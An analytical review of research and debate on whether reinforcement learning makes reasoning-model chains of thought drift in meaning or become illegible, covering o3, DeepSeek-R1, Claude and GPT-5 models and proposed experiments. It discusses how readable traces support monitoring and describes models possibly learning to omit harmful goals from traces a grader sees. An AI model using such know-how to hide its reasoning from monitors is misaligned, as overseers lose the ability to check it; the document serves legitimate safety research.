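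Theorem 2 states that supervised fine-tuning limits drift if the model's average prediction error on the fine-tuning distribution never rises. The proof splits the drift into two parts. The first is the divergence between human language and the fine-tuning data, which is constant. The second depends on the model's distance from the data, which on average can't exceed its starting value. The total drift therefore has a finite bound.

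The bound may be too large to matter. It includes the greatest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the fine-tuning data. If each token of a 200-token trace were ten times less likely in the fine-tuning data than in human language, the ratio for that trace would be $10^{200}$. The proof also assumes that the fine-tuning distribution gives every possible text some probability, whereas a real dataset is a finite list that a model can memorise. The bound doesn't protect against drift if the example traces are odd, which is one possible explanation for the loops in o3 after its safety training.

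*Theorem 3: any limit on drift also limits the reward.* The best possible policy always gives the most probable correct answer. Human language includes wrong answers, so a policy that never gives one has infinite drift. Mixing a little of this policy into the best model within a given drift limit raises the reward. The mixture must exceed the limit, or the original model wouldn't have been the best within it. A looser limit therefore always allows a higher reward.

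The weakness is that the best policy has infinite drift merely because it is never wrong, even if all its traces are in perfect English. Suppose people answer a question correctly 70% of the time. A model answers correctly 99% of the time, and writes the same kinds of trace as people do for each answer. Its drift is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.99} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.01} \approx 0.78 \text{ nats}$$

This model would fall within a limit of 1 nat, and no word in its traces has changed meaning. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show how much reward is lost under a given limit.

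They anticipate the objection that the drift may lie entirely in the answers. On a task that people find hard, they argue, human traces mostly lead to wrong answers. If a model kept those traces but gave correct answers, it would have to interpret the traces differently, which is also a change of meaning. This is right for a model that keeps the faulty traces, but a model can also write better ones, with correct reasoning in plain English that few people would have thought of. Such traces would raise the measured drift because they are rare in human language, but a reader could still follow them.

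Sullivan and Koller conclude that progress through reinforcement learning requires accepting more and more language drift. Their Theorem 3 supports this only for drift as they define it, and they have not yet tested it experimentally. They cite DeepSeek's finding that rewarding a consistent language hurt performance slightly. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* cites a contrary case, in which a small model rewarded only for accuracy stopped reasoning in the required language, and a language-consistency reward fixed this without reducing accuracy. Neither result concerns word meanings, but the second shows that constraining reasoning traces does not always hurt performance.

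### Readers who guess the answer

Sullivan and Koller used three base models small enough to train many times: Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3, with about 1 billion parameters each, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion. They trained each model on GSM8K in two ways, by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer and by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. They ran each combination with five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs.

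To measure legibility, they cut each trace at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models read each partial trace without seeing the question and guessed the final answer. A guess counted as right if it matched the answer given by the model that wrote the trace, even if that answer was wrong.

The table shows accuracy before and after training, and the difference in legibility between the two methods. For the base models, a correct answer in either of two places counts, because these models often answered the question and then invented new questions. The legibility figures are areas between two curves, not percentage points. A negative value means that it was harder to make predictions from the reinforcement learning traces.

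| Model | Base, first answer | Base, last answer | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Legibility difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 |

When Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints of similar accuracy, the differences hardly changed (−0.28, −0.18 and 0.01), so the weaker results of reinforcement learning in Llama and Gemma don't explain them.

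Legibility is only a proxy for drift, however. The readers may have seen many solutions like GSM8K's in their training, which could make the traces of models fine-tuned on those solutions easier for them to follow. The readers have between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, so a person or a larger model might be able to follow a style that they can't. The result also depends on where the decisive calculation falls. A model that finishes the sum halfway through a trace will seem more legible than one that finishes it in the last line, even if both are equally clear.

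The comparison is also limited to two trained models. Without scores for the base models, the gap could mean that reinforcement learning made traces harder to follow, that fine-tuning made them easier to follow, or both.

In a second test, the readers were the other four runs of the same model trained by the same method. The Llama and Gemma runs trained by reinforcement learning predicted one another's answers less well than the fine-tuned runs did, by 0.17 and 0.09 respectively. For Qwen, the reinforcement learning runs did better, by 0.56. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each Llama and Gemma run developed its own way of writing, so even a model with the same training might be a poor monitor.

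A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning made the traces harder for every model to predict from. The sibling runs would then do worse too, even if none of them had a private vocabulary. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could have each run read its own partial traces under the same conditions, without the question. A run with its own conventions should predict from its own traces much better than its siblings do.

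### Whether new tasks cause drift

Sullivan and Koller propose that drift is a side effect of learning to do something new. If the base model can already solve a task, reinforcement learning only has to make the successful behaviour more common, and the model's language can stay much the same. If the base model can't solve the task, training has to find new behaviour, which may include new ways of using words.

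Their main evidence comes from Qwen. The base model already solved about 61% of the problems if a correct answer in either position counts. Most of its improvement came from learning to stop after the first answer. On the same count, Llama rose from 8% to 23% and Gemma from 3% to 12%, so both had more to learn. Both also show a negative legibility difference.

The evidence is thin because Qwen is the only model on its side of the comparison. Qwen is also larger, had different training data and is much better at arithmetic, and any of these could explain its clearer traces. Gemma fits the hypothesis less well, because it started with the lowest accuracy but shows a smaller difference than Llama. Sullivan and Koller's explanation is that Gemma rarely succeeded, so training had little to reinforce. At a success rate of 1%, about half of all groups of 64 responses contain no correct answer, and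 such groups provide no learning signal for GRPO. This explanation is plausible, but it means that the hypothesis predicts the most drift on tasks that are new but not too hard, and that prediction is more difficult to test.

Neutral drift, by contrast, predicts that Qwen's bystander words would drift, because Qwen got some answers right and some wrong on many problems, so those words should have received plenty of random credit. Yet its traces were as legible as those of the fine-tuned runs. Either neutral drift was weak in these runs, or the readers couldn't detect it because swapping one suitable word for another doesn't make an answer harder to guess.

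A better test would keep the model fixed and vary the task, for example by training Qwen on problems it can't yet solve. The reverse could be tested by training the two OLMo 2 checkpoints from the random-reward experiment on the same task, since they share an architecture but differ in their earlier training.

### The cost of the dog

One trace suggests a change in what a phrase refers to. In the problem, John adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, which costs $100 before a 30% discount, and the task is to find the cost of the grooming. The fine-tuned Llama calculates the discount and subtracts it. The Llama trained by reinforcement learning writes that "the cost of the dog is $100", subtracts $30 to get the cost "of the dog after the discount", and concludes that the grooming costs $70. The answer is correct, but the problem doesn't include a price for the dog.

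Sullivan and Koller cite this as a case where drift has changed what the model's terms refer to, but a single trace can't establish that. The model may have misread the question and attached the $100 to the wrong noun, which would be an ordinary error. Or it may have meant the cost of having the dog groomed and expressed it badly. The model still uses the usual word for grooming in the last line of the trace.

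In other traces, the Llama model trained by reinforcement learning does the arithmetic correctly but mislabels a quantity. In a problem about DVD sales, it writes that the number of "customers who bought 2 DVDs" is 2 × 2 = 4, when there were two customers and four is the number of DVDs. In another, it gives the total number of sheep in three cities as 240, then adds the sheep from one of those cities to reach the correct total of 260. The model seems to fill a standard sentence ("The number of … is …") with nouns from the question, even when they don't fit the quantity.

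Answer-only reward would allow this, because it also reinforces words that did not contribute to a correct answer. The next step of the calculation depends on the number, and the noun beside it has little effect on the answer. But a loosely attached noun has not necessarily taken on a new meaning, since the model would use a new meaning consistently.

New problems that give two prices, such as $300 for a dog and $100 for its grooming, could settle the matter. If the model regularly wrote that the cost of the dog was $100, the phrase would have come to mean the cost of grooming. If it wrote $300, the original trace was probably a slip, or a shortcut that worked only because the original problem had no other price to confuse it with. Running the same problems on the base model would show whether the habit came from reinforcement learning.

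The guessing test would not detect this kind of change. A reader who sees "$100 − $30 =" can predict 70 whether the sentence mentions a dog or a groomer, and because readers never see the question, they can't tell that it doesn't include the dog's price.

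## Other model families and the dispute over whether drift is the default

Researchers have reported strange reasoning traces in several model families besides o3. Most reports describe hard-to-read text, and few include tests of whether any word changed meaning. They still matter to the dispute over whether outcome-based reinforcement learning changes word meanings by default or o3 is an unusual case.

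### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero is one of the closest things to a large public test of reinforcement learning with almost no pressure on the reasoning trace. *DeepSeek-R1* describes R1-Zero's traces as hard to read and sometimes mixing English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model, which was trained on text in several languages, especially those two.

When a model writes a Chinese word in an English sentence, such as 至少 where it used to write "at least", the form changes but a reader who knows both languages understands the sentence as before. R1-Zero's poor readability could also come partly from words that took on new meanings, but checking this would require labeling the senses of words in outputs from several R1-Zero checkpoints.

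DeepSeek tested the effects of its language reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had already fine-tuned on reasoning traces. Without the reward, the model's language became steadily less consistent during reinforcement learning. With it, the language stayed stable, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly lower. The test doesn't show how much the reward would affect scores in a model of R1's size.

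The reward is the share of words in the target language. Small differences in it can put strong pressure on the trace because GRPO divides each score's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 responses to a question are correct, with eight entirely in English and eight with 5% of their words in Chinese. The scores differ by only 0.05, but the standard deviation is 0.025, so the English responses get an advantage of +1 and the mixed ones get −1. Correct and wrong responses would get the same advantages if half the group had failed.

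Even so, this pressure doesn't protect meanings. "Watchers" counts as an English word whether it refers to guards or to a grader.

### Jose's study and the hosting problem

Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) seemed to show that the problem extended well beyond OpenAI. For the R1 test, Jose used 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, and removed the answer choices to make them harder. He sampled three responses per question and had GPT-4o score each trace, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. Nostalgebraist quotes average scores of 4.59 for R1-Zero, 4.30 for R1, 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for smaller models fine-tuned on R1's output.

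Anyone can run R1, but it needs powerful servers, so Jose used OpenRouter, which passes requests on to hosting companies. Nostalgebraist suspected that one of these companies had set up the model incorrectly. A faulty setup can make R1 produce a nearly random mixture of words and fragments, in its final answers as well as its traces. O3's strange passages instead keep returning to the same few words.

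In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), Nostalgebraist uses the same code to send the same questions to a different host, Novita. The table compares the results with Jose's data, which came from the host Targon.

| Measure | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

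No trace from Novita scored above 5, but the paper reports that 29.4% of R1's traces scored above 7. GPT-4o rated the three worst Novita traces "moderately legible" and mainly cited repetition, unclear phrasing and chemical notation as problems.

Targon and Novita both seem to have used the same 8-bit compression on R1's weights, and Novita's version gave better answers. This is evidence against the possibility that compression had damaged the version of R1 run by the hosts with legible output. That possibility came from Jose's earlier recollection that those hosts were the ones that compressed the weights.

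The difference was largest on the questions where Targon's traces were worst, averaging 7 or more. On these, 78% of Targon's answers and 48% of Novita's were wrong. The questions were hard on both hosts, since Novita's overall error rate was only 29%, but difficulty alone can't explain the gap between the hosts. Part of the gap may come from choosing the questions by Targon's worst results, and a fresh sample from Targon would have shown how much.

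Jose accepted that bad hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper doesn't support some of its claims. He added that the judge had given inflated scores to some traces that were legible but hard to follow. In a comment on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, another person describes similar trouble reproducing the R1 result. But the rerun didn't include R1-Zero or QwQ. Jose thinks his results for Qwen models depend less on the host, but he isn't confident.

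He also stands by some evidence that models use illegible text. In one test, he removed the illegible passages and checked whether the models still reached the right answer. In another, he sampled 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found almost no overall relation between legibility and correctness, although on many individual questions legible traces did better or worse than illegible ones.

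These results can both be true. A garbled passage may contain a number that the model needs later, so removing the passage does harm, even though a clear version would have served at least as well. Jose and Nostalgebraist agree on this distinction. Neither test shows that the strange words had acquired meanings, because the useful part of a passage may be only the number.

A comment on *Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* suggests that results of this kind may seem to conflict because the experiments tested models at different stages. Models may first produce gibberish that does nothing, then use it in ways that ordinary words could replace, and finally come to depend on it. To test this, researchers would have to run the same removal test on successive checkpoints of one model.

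### Foreign words, shorthand and gibberish

The system card for OpenAI's coding model *GPT-5.3-Codex* gives a clearer measurement. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2.

Apollo reports that these non-Latin words were often coherent substitutions within English sentences, so they mostly kept their usual meanings. They were also more common when the model's reasoning degraded into repetitive loops, so a few bad traces could account for much of the total. If loops made up 1% of all reasoning tokens and half the tokens in them were non-Latin, loops alone would make 0.5% of all reasoning tokens non-Latin.

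The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn studied similar mixing in DeepSeek V3.2, as well as the model's tendency to write more tersely as a trace goes on. While solving puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model dropped verbs and spaces and shortened the names, writing "Dg" for "Dog" and "Fs" for "Fish".

1a3orn concludes that DeepSeek V3.2 was imitating people's hurried notes when it abbreviated words, rather than inventing a code to save tokens. DeepSeek penalises long traces in V3.2's training, but the abbreviations in these examples didn't shorten them. "Dog" and "Fish" each take one token, while "Dg" and "Fs" each take two. One abbreviated passage came to 92 tokens, and 1a3orn's version with full words came to 89. The model also sometimes replaced a Chinese character with one that had the same pronunciation but made no sense. People make this mistake when they type Chinese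 phonetically, which a language model doesn't do.

This is good evidence about where the shorthand came from, but reinforcement learning could still have made it more common after the model learned it from human text. The abbreviations also change the form of words rather than their meaning, since "Dg" still refers to the dog.

Meta's report on CWM, its open code model, describes a different problem. Gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning, but it can increase later if some responses that contain it succeed, especially in software tasks where the model acts over many steps. Nostalgebraist accepts this as evidence that reinforcement learning can reinforce gibberish. This evidence shows a loss of legibility but doesn't show whether the gibberish had a meaning.

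### What the three sides claim

Schoen argues that outcome-based reinforcement learning produces significant semantic drift unless developers act to prevent it. He doesn't claim that models invent a new language, that loops are normal or that drift is unavoidable. He expects that measures that take few resources could prevent much of the drift without a large loss of performance, although he is unsure whether they would also make traces more honest. To support his claim about drift, he cites the o3 checkpoints, earlier agents whose language drifted, and the way people's private notes become hard for anyone else to read.

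Nostalgebraist's claim, which is mainly about legibility, is that the need to solve hard problems doesn't strongly favour either clear or unclear traces at current levels of ability. How legible the traces are therefore depends on the model's starting point and the details of its training. Nostalgebraist has read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and others, and found all of them much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably had more reinforcement learning. If o3's style were the default, Nostalgebraist would expect another developer to have produced it by using a simple recipe and ignoring legibility.

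1a3orn puts more weight on mid-training. Developers now often train a new model on an older model's traces before reinforcement learning, so the new model's style comes largely from those traces, as Olmo 3's use of "wait" seems to. 1a3orn regards o3's repetitive oddities as a weakness that a better training setup would remove. 1a3orn also counts o3 and the later OpenAI models that may have inherited these oddities as a single piece of evidence.

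1a3orn also suspected at first that the published o3 excerpts were unusually extreme examples. Another commenter pointed out that the odd words were more common in o3's answers to GPQA questions than in tests for scheming, and that "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent as in web text. 1a3orn then agreed that the words were very common, but remained wary of drawing conclusions from a few selected traces.

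The three disagree less about meanings than they appear to. 1a3orn wouldn't be surprised if models gave words somewhat more formal meanings, such as "watchers" for the grader, but thinks this is far from a new language. Schoen replies that nobody is arguing for a new language, and that the changes in o3 went beyond using words slightly more formally. Nostalgebraist's view of legibility is compatible with either position.

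### What developers have disclosed about training on traces

A readable trace from a commercial model is hard to interpret without knowing whether training rewarded readability. Developers have disclosed several ways that training acted on traces, some of them accidental.

| Model | How training acted on the trace |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Fine-tuning on example traces, a language reward and a harmlessness reward |
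| DeepSeek V3.2 | A length penalty and a language reward |
| o3 | Fine-tuning on traces that discuss safety policies |
| Claude Opus 4 | Traces visible to the oversight signal |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Traces visible to the reward in about 8% of episodes, by mistake |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Traces visible to a grader used in 1.5% of episodes, by mistake |

In training R1, DeepSeek judged helpfulness from the final summary alone, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but it judged harmlessness from the whole response, including the trace. It applied both rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning.

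Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* attributes the 8% figure for Claude Mythos Preview to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). An earlier, separate error exposed traces in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. For Opus 4, Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid training on traces at all.

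Showing a grader the trace matters only if it changes the score. OpenAI compared graders with and without access to the trace and found no easily measured effect on the rewards. Its monitorability score also stayed fairly constant over the affected training. Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence that the harm was small, but notes that both checks could miss a weak effect. For example, a grader might mark down only the rare traces that mention a harmful goal, and the model would learn to omit such remarks. Neither check was designed to detect a change in what individual words mean.

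A developer can test for such an effect directly by altering only the trace and checking whether the reward changes, as Redwood Research suggests. Redwood also suggests reading 100 random inputs to the reward model. This would almost certainly reveal an error that affects 8% of episodes, since the chance of missing it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. But it would have only about a 1% chance of revealing an error that affects one episode in 10,000.

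Even without such errors, rewarding good-looking answers would still put indirect pressure on the reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks this pressure is probably strong in Anthropic's models, which don't sharply separate thinking from answering and sometimes do their thinking in the answer. He guesses it matters more than the accidental exposure. 1a3orn argues that models can also inherit a style from the traces of earlier models, including any effects of past pressure on those traces.

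### Whether hidden pressure can explain legible traces

These disclosures changed the argument about Claude. As Nostalgebraist understood Anthropic's earlier statements, the company had stopped directly rewarding traces by the time of Claude 4.5 but still fine-tuned its models on traces from their predecessors. The newer models' traces remained easy to read, which suggested that starting reinforcement learning with a model that already reasoned legibly was enough to keep its reasoning legible.

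Schoen had long suspected that Anthropic's training put pressure on the trace. The accidental exposure in later models weakened Nostalgebraist's example. Schoen thinks people who see a trace in polished, friendly English should ask what pressure produced it. If they instead assume that the developer has become better at training, they may not ask whether the model has learned to leave things out. He suspects the same of the newer GPT-5 models, whose traces are closer to ordinary assistant prose than o3's.

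Nostalgebraist replied that this view seemed compatible with any observation. Under it, illegible traces count as evidence for drift, while legible ones mean the developer must have applied some countermeasure, or at least nobody can show that it didn't. Schoen had first cited R1's illegible traces in Jose's paper as evidence for drift, then, when Nostalgebraist called R1's traces legible, cited it as a model whose developers had intervened.

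Since fine-tuning on traces had made o3 less legible, Nostalgebraist also doubted that accidental exposure to a grader would make Claude more legible.

Schoen again answered that fine-tuning on traces and rewarding them are different kinds of pressure. He also noted that DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero without countermeasures and saw readability problems, then added countermeasures for R1 and saw fewer. The comparison supports his view about legibility, but DeepSeek changed several things between the two models and reports no measurements of meaning for either.

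He says the other side's theory, that every strange trace results from a faulty setup, can also explain anything after the fact and wouldn't have predicted the non-English words in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nostalgebraist says that new oddities in an OpenAI model fit the view that OpenAI's models are peculiar, but admits that this explanation came after the fact.

The objection to Schoen's view is weaker if the view includes an estimate of how often developers apply pressure. Suppose traces stay legible only under pressure, and 80% of developers apply it. A randomly chosen model then has an 80% chance of being legible. If that chance is 95% under the rival view, each legible family multiplies the odds of Schoen's view against the rival by 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84. Nine independent legible families would reduce those odds to about a fifth of what they were.

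The real reduction would be smaller, however, because the families aren't independent. Developers train models on traces from one another's models. Olmo 3, for example, was trained on traces from QwQ. Also, the calculation is about legibility, whereas Schoen's main claim is about meaning. A model family is evidence against that claim only if someone has checked that its words kept their meanings, and reading a few fluent traces isn't enough to show that.

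### A model trained from a clean base

The dispute would be easier to settle with a model whose training history is known. Its pretraining data would contain no reasoning written by other models, which would mean removing much recent web text. During reinforcement learning, a program would check short final answers, and there would be no length penalty, language reward or KL penalty. Keeping the answers short would also limit the indirect pressure on the reasoning that comes from rewarding clear prose.

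Neither R1-Zero nor Olmo 3 RL-Zero is a clean test of whether drift is the default. R1-Zero had a format reward and a weak KL penalty, and nobody outside DeepSeek can be sure what its pretraining data contained. Olmo 3 RL-Zero has public checkpoints, but its base model had already learned from other models' reasoning traces.

If Schoen is right, the sense shares of some words will change by more than the noise floor in such a run, and the changes will grow with further training. They should appear even in fluent traces with no loops. If a wide range of words kept their meanings through several runs as extensive as o3's, that would be strong evidence against him.

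If nostalgebraist is right, the legibility of traces will vary between runs with the base model and the training setup, and will not generally decline as models become more capable. This view would be hard to defend if traces from clean runs on many different base models all became as hard to read as o3's. A few words with new meanings in otherwise clear traces would not contradict it.

If 1a3orn is right, the traces should resemble text the model read before reinforcement learning. A model that had no reasoning traces to imitate would probably borrow from people's working notes, including their abbreviations and mistakes. Changing the mid-training data should alter the style more than extending the reinforcement learning does. The view would be wrong if runs with very different mid-training data developed the same strange vocabulary, or if that vocabulary had no precedent in the data and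 made the model better at its tasks.

To test these predictions, researchers could take two clean base models and mid-train one of them on clear, human-written solutions. They would then train five copies of each with different random seeds, and measure word meanings and legibility separately. If meanings shifted in all ten runs, drift would look like the default, at least for that training method. If they shifted only in the five runs without the mid-training, the starting point would matter more. If meanings shifted but the traces stayed legible in all ten, Schoen could be right about meaning and Nostalgebraist about legibility.

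The tasks would need to be hard enough that the base models usually fail at first. If Sullivan and Koller are right that drift comes from learning new behaviour, easy tasks could leave meanings unchanged in all ten runs, even if longer training on harder tasks would have changed them.
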